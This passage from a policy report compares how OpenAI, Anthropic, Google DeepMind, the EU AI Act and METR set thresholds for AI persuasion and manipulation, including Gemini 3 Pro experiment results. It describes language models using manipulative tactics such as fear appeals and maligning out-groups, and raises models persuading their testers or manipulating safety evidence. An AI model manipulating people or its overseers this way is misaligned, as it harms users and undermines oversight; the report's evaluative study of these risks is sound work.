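Goldman and Kahn reported another objection in *Fortune*, from Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics. She said the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. This is an objection to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A chatbot that ruined one child's life would fall far short of that definition, and OpenAI meant its other policies to deal with such cases. Whether those policies work is a separate question from where to set a catastrophe threshold.

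Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as AI systems seemed close to posing it. OpenAI's last scores on the Reddit test partly support her concern, because they were not far below the level OpenAI had called superhuman, but they are weak evidence about real harm.

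### The best case for OpenAI

A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is more "amorphous and ambivalent" than the risk that AI will help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

A company can train a model to refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen and lose very little that ordinary users want. Persuasive ability is much harder to separate from usefulness, because a model needs it to encourage a patient to take their medicine or help a charity write an appeal. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A safeguard that made a model less persuasive would also damage these uses, so it makes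 some sense to restrict how people use the ability rather than the ability itself.

There is also a good argument for monitoring use after release, because a company that watches its own platform may detect repetition and fake accounts that would not appear in a short laboratory test. A threshold without a reliable test can also do harm, because a reassuring score on a test based on a Reddit forum might make everyone less careful.

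This is a strong case against the thresholds OpenAI wrote in 2023, but a weaker one for dropping persuasion from the framework. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its Research Categories, which have no fixed threshold and commit the company only to developing better tests and threat models. Monitoring also comes too late for the worst case. It cannot protect employees who talk to a model before release or detect what a thief does with a stolen copy. The 2025 framework partly covers the risk to employees, because one Research Category deals with models that deceive or otherwise act to undermine their safeguards. It does not mention models that persuade their testers with good arguments.

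### Anthropic's position

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a different reason for leaving persuasion out. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the equivalent of OpenAI's framework, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be a risk and said it was consulting experts. But it believed the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments".

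Anthropic accepted that persuasion might be dangerous but said it didn't know enough to write a rule, which is close to saying that persuasion fails on measurability. This position is more modest than OpenAI's and easier to defend. Yet the same policy had a list for capabilities that could pose serious risks but whose thresholds and safeguards were still unclear, and Anthropic promised ongoing assessments of anything on it. The only entry was cyber operations. Persuasion seems to fit the list's description well, and Anthropic did not explain why it put persuasion in a footnote instead.

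Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the footnote, and the change log gives no reason for removing it. This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems (ones pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but none for persuasion. Anthropic says the policy covers the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most, and that its usage rules and its research on societal impacts address other concerns.

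Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk could cover persuasion. It includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest would surely threaten to cause that. But Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has no separate threat model for persuasion. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, lists the three threat models that Anthropic used: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

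Anthropic's policy addresses whether a model would manipulate people, but sets no limit on how good at it the model may become. Anthropic recommends that developers of powerful models look for evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or manipulate users. It also warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might manipulate the evidence, so people should treat that evidence with suspicion.

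Anthropic has a second document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework. When Anthropic announced it in December 2025, it did not list manipulation among the risks the framework covered. On its voluntary commitments page, Anthropic now lists harmful manipulation and says that the framework has a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks. This implies that the tiers cover manipulation. If they do, Anthropic has a scale for manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators but not in the policy that sets out its own view of best practice.

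### OpenAI's revisions in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in response to laws in California and the European Union, whose code of practice deals with harmful manipulation. The framework names manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Its definition of manipulation covers the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference.

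For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and describes three tiers of capability. For manipulation it does neither, though it says that "this risk tier" may change substantially after further research. It calls its approach "exploratory" because manipulation is such a new area of systemic risk, even though it had published a four-level scale for this danger in 2023. It repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

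Under a cautious rule in the document, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It cannot apply this rule to manipulation, because without tiers there is no threshold to cross.

The two documents also define harm differently. The document for regulators covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This bar is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI can call manipulation a systemic risk in the document for regulators and exclude it from the Framework without contradicting itself. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

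In August, OpenAI began to rewrite its safety rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it did so because a forthcoming model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded by securing its research environments, monitoring its models' written reasoning more widely and doing more alignment research. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. Persuasion no longer has a capability threshold that could trigger the same response.

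The changes since then have also been about keeping models under control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, sets out early guidelines for documenting that a training run is safe. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has headings on containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company, preventing misuse after release and responding to incidents. None of the headings is about persuasion, and there is no sign that OpenAI has restored the category.

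## Google DeepMind's critical level for harmful manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has the same definition.

A model reaches this Critical Capability Level (CCL) when its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" among the people who talk to it in "identified high stakes contexts", and this can reasonably be expected to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google treats this as a misuse risk, in which somebody uses the model to manipulate other people.

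### What the definition requires

Google includes severe harm in its definition of a CCL, whereas OpenAI's 2023 levels described only how persuasive a model was. To set a CCL, Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar order of work. Under this approach, a very persuasive model doesn't reach the CCL unless its persuasiveness leads to severe harm.

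Google gives no number for "substantially". It could mean a shift of 5 points on a 100-point scale or half of all listeners changing sides. "Systematically" presumably excludes a model that happens to persuade one suggestible person, but Google doesn't say how many people or topics the effect has to cover. A strict reading of "beliefs and behavior" requires evidence of both, which matters because the petition studies found no link between the two.

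The "identified high stakes contexts" are easier to work with than OpenAI's "almost anyone" because a tester can pick a context and run an experiment in it. Google doesn't list them in the framework, but its later experiments used public policy, finance and health. However, a model could be dangerous in a context that nobody has identified. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran those experiments at Google DeepMind, say mental health, companionship and romance may also matter. Fraudsters would probably make romance a priority.

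The change must also happen through interactions with the model. The definition therefore seems to exclude a model that writes highly persuasive fake news for a propagandist to distribute, whereas OpenAI's 2023 category covered articles as well as conversations.

The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" has two possible readings. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that severe harm starts at 1,000 deaths, and that a model adds one in 100 to the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people. The additional expected harm is

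10,000 × 1/100 = 100 deaths per year.

Google doesn't say whether the expected harm itself has to be severe or whether a severe event only has to become more likely. This model is well below the level on the first reading but may have reached it on the second. Unlike OpenAI, Google also doesn't put a figure on severe harm.

Google explains in a footnote that "additional" means additional to a world without generative AI. This fixed baseline stops the standard from slipping. If each model were compared only with the previous one, the capacity for harm could grow a great deal in small steps without any model reaching the critical level. But a world without generative AI no longer exists, so someone has to imagine what fraudsters and campaigners would achieve in it with call centres, leaflets and hired writers. The result depends a great deal on which of these the model has to outperform.

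Google labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is new. Google still tests models against the level and reports whether they have reached it. For biological and similar weapons, Google has also added a lower tier, called a Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Manipulation has no such tier yet, so a model that could cause significant but not severe harm by manipulating people would not cross any threshold.

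### What reaching the level would trigger

Google could not release a model that reached this level to outside users until it had built safeguards, tested them and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, closing accounts and checking users' identities. Google would also have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is now acceptable, and an internal governance body would have to approve the release. If the model posed a material risk to public safety that Google had not dealt with, it would aim to inform governments.

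These requirements apply to release outside the company. Google could keep training the model and using it internally, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. Those measures are reasonable protection against a dishonest employee, but they don't address Mowshowitz's worry about a model that persuades the people testing it. Google would have to detect that under a different part of the framework, which covers models that undermine human control.

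Google also recommends a level of protection against theft called Security Level 2+. It consists of the second level of a scale from the research institute RAND, plus defences against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. These defences include staff dedicated to insider threats and a response team on call day and night. Version 3.1 raised the recommendations for manipulation, weapons and cyberattacks to this level. Google recommends a higher level only for the two AI research thresholds.

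Google doesn't recommend a higher security level for manipulation because the harm would arrive more slowly than in other areas and society has workable defences against large-scale manipulation. Both reasons count against security measures that would hold back innovation. OpenAI could have used much the same facts to argue that persuasion fails its test for instantaneous or irremediable harm. Google uses them to decide how strict security should be. That seems the better use, because we can expect time to respond to slow harm but still need to look for it.

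The reasons are weaker for a stolen model than for one that Google still controls. Google can withdraw its model or add safeguards when problems appear, but a thief can remove the safeguards from a stolen copy, and nobody can recall it.

Google defines the level against a baseline without generative AI, but when it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take account of other companies' models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release adds little risk, because a fraudster could use the rival's model instead. But if five companies reason this way, each can be right that its own model makes little difference while the five together do severe harm. Google acknowledges part of this problem when it writes that its protections will work only if the whole industry adopts them.

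A model below the level needs none of this. Google deems its manipulation risk acceptable, so the test for whether a model has reached the level matters a great deal.

### The Gemini 3 Pro test

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 were in the adversarial condition, where Google instructed a chatbot to persuade them of a particular position and gave it a set of optional manipulative tactics. The other 189 saw flashcards with common arguments for or against the position.

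Everyone rated their opinion before and after. The researchers also recorded whether participants were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition on the topic, then compared the chatbot with the flashcards using odds ratios.

Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures. The difference between them was not statistically significant. Google reported that the results were not near the alert threshold and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL.

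Google did not say what the alert threshold is, which measures count towards it, or whether a model has to exceed it on one measure or all of them. Readers therefore know that Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards, but not how much better it would have had to do to reach the threshold.

The cybersecurity part of the same report is more informative because it includes a second, harder test, which the manipulation part lacks. Gemini 3 Pro set off the alert by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. Google then gave it 13 harder challenges that simulated complete attacks, and it finished none of them. People can disagree about whether those 13 challenges are hard enough, but the result makes it clear why Google thought the model was still below the critical level.

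Google had also done more to connect skill with harm for hacking than for manipulation. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, divided each into stages, and asked experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI might automate. For manipulation, it used an earlier classification of possible harms, including financial loss and damage to democracy, and focused on the areas where its experts thought severe harm was "least remote". The report doesn't estimate how much harm a given odds ratio would cause.

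The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is reassuring only if that model was safely below the critical level, and the study was probably too small to detect a moderate improvement. Google reports 610 participants in total, so it presumably divided the 421 between the two models. Suppose that about 210 people talked to each model, and that 40% of those who talked to Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro would then have needed to persuade about 54% for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. A rise from 40% to 47% would be valuable to a political campaign, but it would most likely have gone undetected.

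Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when its only task was to help a simulated user decide. Google found no sign that this made it more effective. Google based its judgement mainly on efficacy because the CCL concerns what someone misusing the model could achieve.

Outside testers also looked at propensity. One group sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. In August 2025, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus almost always attempted persuasion on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT and Claude models had improved but Gemini had become worse. Propensity doesn't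 bear directly on the CCL, since a model can readily attempt persuasion and be bad at it, but it does affect how much work a misuser would have to do.

### Policy, finance and health

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published a much larger set of experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in nine studies. The studies covered three topics in each of the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read one-sided flashcards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The rest talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was not instructed to manipulate and was told not to deceive or invent facts. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges.

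In the policy studies, the model argued for or against a national policy. Participants could then agree to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. The group did not exist, but participants learned this only afterwards.

In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one while the model promoted one of the two. Afterwards, they could ask to see a financial adviser and could stake a real bonus of about £1 on the strategy they had chosen.

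In the health studies, participants chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser, or give up some of their bonus for a three- to seven-day trial supply.

The table shows how many people in each group showed each measured outcome, with the odds ratio relative to the flashcard group in brackets. A belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the model's side, and as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80 or more.

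| Subject and outcome | Flashcards | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 56% (1.46) | 55% (1.39) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 49% (2.10) | 46% (1.83) |
| Policy: agreed to sign | 34% | 40% (1.34) | 39% (1.25) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 49% (4.76) | 42% (3.53) |
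| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 65% (3.44) | 62% (3.05) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 20% (1.20) | 19% (1.16) |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 62% (1.52) | 60% (1.38) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 59% (1.04) | 50% (0.73) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 55% (1.42) | 41% (0.79) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.07) | 21% (1.05) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 11% (1.16) | 10% (1.02) |

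The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. When instructed to manipulate, it did significantly better than the flashcards on three of the four measures for both policy and finance, but on only one for health. Without those instructions, it did significantly worse than the flashcards at strengthening people's beliefs about supplements.

The model changed people's behaviour less than their beliefs. On finance, it nearly tripled the share of people whose view strengthened, but raised the share who staked their bonus by only about 10 points. Its effect on donations was too small to distinguish from chance. The critical level would therefore be noticeably harder to reach under the strict reading of Google's definition, which requires a model to change both beliefs and behaviour.

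The gap between finance and health depends heavily on the flashcards. When instructed to manipulate, the model strengthened the beliefs of 59% of people in the health studies and 49% in the finance studies. The health flashcards, which took the form of reviews by a focus group, strengthened 58% of beliefs on their own, compared with only 17% for the finance flashcards. That difference largely explains the odds ratios of 1.04 for health and 4.76 for finance. If the health flashcards had been less persuasive and the finance flashcards more persuasive, the ranking might have changed.

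Participants found the model less impressive on health, so the flashcards probably aren't the whole explanation. When the model was given only its goal, they rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5 in the health studies and 4.3 in the policy studies. They also found it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training on medical subjects made it stick closely to its instructions.

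This is a problem for the critical level because Google defines additional harm relative to a world without generative AI, and the flashcards have to represent that world. They may be a fair substitute for a leaflet, but they are a poor one for a telephone salesman or a skilled recruiter, both of whom existed long before chatbots. Experiments that compare AI with expert human persuaders use a more demanding baseline.

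### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues found statistically significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. Participants in India were more likely to act in the policy and health studies, by agreeing to a petition or a consultation or by giving up money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. The UK and the US differed significantly in only five of 12 comparisons. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

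These comparisons show how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, but not how much of that was due to the AI. The researchers combined all three groups in each country, including the people who had only read flashcards, and did not report separate odds ratios by country. In an invented example, 50% of Indian participants sign after reading flashcards and 56% after talking to the model, compared with 30% and 36% of British participants. The overall signing rate would be much higher in India, but the model would have added 6 percentage points in both countries.

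People in different countries clearly respond to these tasks differently, which is a good reason to test a model in more than one. The study does not show whether Gemini 3 Pro is more manipulative, by Google's definition, in India than in the UK. The researchers also adapted the policies and funds to each country, which makes the comparison more uncertain.

### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

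Akbulut and colleagues also used the policy conversations to compare propensity with efficacy. They had another AI model search the transcripts for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to conform. The tested model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal.

That is more than three times as many, yet the two versions had almost the same effect on people. They flipped 49% and 46% of opposing beliefs on policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were less likely to adopt the position the model argued for when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

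The tactics may not have caused these results. A model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, so guilt would be associated with failure even if it helped a little. The AI judge was also unreliable on difficult examples. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear cases, but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include borderline cases. Such errors can hide a real connection between tactics and results.

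Elsewhere, instructions to manipulate did raise the share of strengthened beliefs, from 42% to 49% on finance and from 50% to 59% on health. They also raised the share of flipped beliefs on health from 41% to 55%. Even so, a developer could train a model to stop using all eight tactics, and the model might still be nearly as persuasive.

### From an odds ratio to "level not reached"

The later experiments make Google's judgement of November 2025 harder to interpret. The petition and donation tasks in the 610-person test match the policy part of the larger study, and all the participants were British. If that test covered only policy, Google drew a conclusion about high-stakes contexts in general from a domain where the model turned out to be only moderately effective. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary of the research, says that success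 in one domain does not predict success in another.

On finance, Gemini 3 Pro arguably meets the first half of the definition. It flipped 65% of opposing views, compared with 35% for the flashcards, in a subject Google chose for its high stakes. Many people would call that change substantial, and an effect found across hundreds of participants could be called systematic. The case for "not reached" then depends mostly on the second half, about severe harm, and Google has published no calculation for it.

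If 1% of people approached by a fraudulent investment scheme would hand over £5,000 without AI, the odds ratio of 1.52 for staking the bonus would raise that share to about 1.5%. A scheme that reached 10 million people would gain about 51,000 extra victims and £256 million, while one that reached 100,000 would gain about 510 extra victims and £2.6 million. The odds ratio is the same in both cases, so no odds ratio can mark the critical level unless Google also assumes how many people the manipulator would reach and how much each could lose.

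The sketch favours the fraudster by assuming that an effect on a £1 bonus would carry over to £5,000 of savings, when people are likely to be more careful with larger sums. Much of what the study counts as success was also harmless. The model promoted the stable fund as well as the risky one, so some participants it "flipped" ended up with a sensible spread of large companies. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may also have helped people understand the technical details of the choice, which would not be manipulation.

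Other features of the experiments could lead them to understate the risk. Research ethics kept Akbulut and colleagues from prompting the model as aggressively with real people as with simulated users, and a criminal would have no such limit. Each participant had a single text conversation with a chatbot that knew little about them, whereas Google's definition refers to changes "over the course of interactions", which could include months of contact with somebody lonely. King also cautions that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

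Google's test is still much closer to its definition than OpenAI's Reddit grades and codeword games were to OpenAI's definition. It uses real people, a comparison group and choices involving a little money, and Google has released the materials so that others can repeat it. The conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro is probably right, because the effects on behaviour were small and the results show no sign of harm on a severe scale. But that conclusion rests on the judgement of Google's experts, and outsiders can't check it from the published figures.

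Google has said that it will extend the research to audio, video and images, and to AI agents that can act for themselves. It is also looking for an ethical way to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence. Its manipulation assessment for Gemini 3 Pro took up about three pages, whereas its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, most of them on the assessment against the critical level. To check such an assessment, outsiders would need to know the alert threshold, the assumed reach of the manipulator and the amount of harm that Google counts as severe.

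## European Union law on manipulation that causes significant harm

Google chose its own critical level, and its own experts judge whether a model has reached it. But a company that offers AI in the European Union must also obey the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 bans certain manipulative practices that cause significant harm. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and limit systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. Developers can do this by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk for which they should set capability thresholds.

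### The ban in Article 5

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which the EU's executive issued in 2025, divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions. All four must hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
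4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques steer behaviour in ways that undermine free choice, often by exploiting a bias or a personal weakness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The ban does not require human intent, because a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if nobody intends or deploys it for a sensitive area such as health or elections.

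The third condition is the main one separating manipulation from persuasion. The Commission interprets it as requiring a substantial effect that goes beyond lawful persuasion. Authorities must consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. This standard comes from consumer law, where the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The Commission notes that the consumer-law version is "not a statistical test", so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of people gave in. Courts judge the typical reaction themselves, drawing on behavioural research. If the manipulation is highly personalised or harms a vulnerable group, an authority can consider specific individuals instead. An experiment like Google's could therefore be useful evidence, but its odds ratio would not decide the case.

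The AI Act doesn't define significant harm. The Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and whether small harms add up. Death and serious injury qualify, but bruises and passing discomfort do not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold for severe harm, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

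One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that a company offers as a guide to healthy living. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to do dangerous things, such as exercising excessively without rest or water. Although the company did not intend this, the ban applies if certain users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice, which they would not otherwise have done, and suffer harm such as a heart attack. The harm need not have happened yet. It is enough that the chatbot can distort some users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and that the company has not taken appropriate precautions.

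National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is the highest fine in the Act, which the Commission gives as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

The ban also prohibits providers from releasing a system, including a general-purpose chatbot, that is reasonably likely to manipulate people in a prohibited way. The Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against misuse they can foresee. Building a very persuasive model doesn't break Article 5 unless the model also uses a prohibited technique and is likely to cause harm.

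### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals more directly with what a model can do. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission has accepted it as an adequate way for companies to show compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code's safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Its lead authors assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these obligations, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text hosted by a non-profit.

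The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model will enable the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be whole populations or individuals who make high-stakes decisions. The Code highlights the risk from conversations with several exchanges, and from influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect. According to the Code, such abilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

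The Code's definition is broader than Google DeepMind's, which requires the change to happen through interactions with the model. The Code's definition could also cover a model that writes propaganda for somebody else to distribute. It includes decision-makers, so it covers cases where a model needs to persuade only one well-placed official. It also counts persuasion as a possible means, although the word "distortion" presumably excludes a model that only informs people well.

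The definition describes a danger without saying how capable a model must be to pose it. Companies have to set that level themselves, using what the Code calls systemic risk tiers, which are capability thresholds under another name. A company must define tiers for each systemic risk, and the tiers must meet three requirements:

- They must be defined "in terms of model capabilities", though they may also take account of propensities, risk estimates and other suitable metrics.
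- They must be measurable.
- They must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

The Code lets a company use other criteria for some risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks it names: manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory therefore can't argue that manipulation is too hard to measure and offer a general assurance instead of tiers. The signatory must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached.

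The company still chooses how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting the criteria in advance at least stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This protection is partial, because the Code lets a company update its framework. But the company has to record what it changed and why, and within five business days give the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

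The Code requires testers to get at least as much out of a model as a realistic misuser could, and companies must normally also bring in independent evaluators. For manipulation, the first requirement conflicts with the ethical limits on experiments with real people. The Code allows simulations, but the company must then show that simulated people react like real ones.

A company can skip the independent evaluation if its new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as one, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This comes close to setting a baseline for persuasion, because it lets companies treat models of that generation as acceptable. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, leading models of the time moved people's opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points.

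If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it continues to develop, release or use the model. It may have to restrict or recall a model that is already on the market. This is stricter than Google's rule for its manipulation threshold, which allows training and internal use to continue.

### METR's blank tier

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows the kind of framework a company would need, with sample wording for each risk. Its first version, based on an earlier draft of the Code, includes a manipulation tier for models that can manipulate people "at scale" into harmful actions they would not otherwise take. A model might do this by exploiting cognitive vulnerabilities, creating "highly persuasive false beliefs" or running deeply personalised campaigns. In a bracketed note, METR calls this definition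 vague and suggests that companies make it more specific.

The tier lists ways to manipulate people but doesn't say how often they must work or how much harm must follow. A model that wrote ordinary scam emails could arguably qualify, because such emails already persuade some people to send money to criminals.

METR removed the wording when it adapted the example to the final Code. The August 2025 version of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* has an ellipsis in place of the manipulation tier's definition, under a note that a company should define a measurable one. The November 2025 version also leaves the definition blank.

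By contrast, METR set numerical thresholds for cyberattack capability. A model reaches the first tier if it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. In November, METR added a second tier at 40 hours. A hacking challenge has a clear success condition, and researchers can time how long an expert takes to meet it, but neither is true of swinging an election. Even for hacking, METR warns that there is no clear way to convert test scores into real-world harm.

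METR's example does list safeguards for manipulation, including not training a model to secretly influence users' opinions, monitoring for large-scale propaganda, and working with social media platforms that use the model. A company that copied the example would know which safeguards to apply at that tier, but not how to tell whether a model had reached it.

METR also mentions persuasion in its November tier for sabotage, which covers models that could undermine a company's own safety work. One sign that a model has reached this tier is "extreme and/or superhuman" ability in a relevant area such as cybersecurity or persuasion. This addresses Mowshowitz's worry about a model that persuades its own testers, but METR does not define "superhuman."

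A company could define the manipulation tier by imitating the cyber tier. For example, using invented numbers, a model might reach the tier if it can persuade 40% of randomly chosen adults to reveal a password in a half-hour conversation, after researchers have told them to protect it. This describes a capability, and researchers could measure it safely with fake passwords. If the company's best model succeeded with 15%, the tier would also be one the company had not reached. The Code requires a safety margin for errors in testing and later improvements, so the company might act when a model reaches 30%.

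The company would still have to explain why it chose 40%. The right level depends on how many people a fraudster could approach, how much each password is worth, and whether people guard a fake password as carefully as a real one. The tier would also be of little use for elections, so the company would probably need another one for them.

### What the signatories have done

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the part on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign, and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* currently covers chemical and biological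 weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not manipulation.

Signing the Code has not led to many published thresholds. METR surveyed twelve companies five months after the Code's publication and found a capability threshold for persuasion only at Google DeepMind. Anthropic implies that its Frontier Compliance Framework has tiers for manipulation.

Google's critical level fits the Code fairly well. It describes a capability, and the Code allows it to refer to severe harm as well. Google also says that its models have not reached this level. The level is less clearly measurable, because Google did not publish the alert threshold it used for Gemini 3 Pro or explain how it would convert an odds ratio into harm. Google may have given the AI Office more detail, because signatories must provide their frameworks unredacted and justify their decisions in a separate report on each model.

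OpenAI's position is harder to reconcile with the Code because its document for regulators covers manipulation without setting any capability levels. The document calls its description a "risk tier", perhaps to meet the requirement, but nobody could measure a tier with no stated level or show that a model had not reached it. Removing persuasion from the Preparedness Framework was not a problem in itself, because a company can cover the risk in a different document.

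The Code requires both a tier and monitoring after release, so the monitoring OpenAI prefers can't replace a tier. On a plain reading, OpenAI's published document falls short of the Code, though the AI Office may have seen more than the public has. Falling short would not automatically break the law, because the Code is voluntary, but OpenAI would then need another way to show that it was meeting its obligations under the Act.

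The Commission has been able to enforce those obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code doesn't say how a company should measure a manipulation tier, so the Commission has to decide whether a description like OpenAI's is enough.

### Judging a practice or a capability

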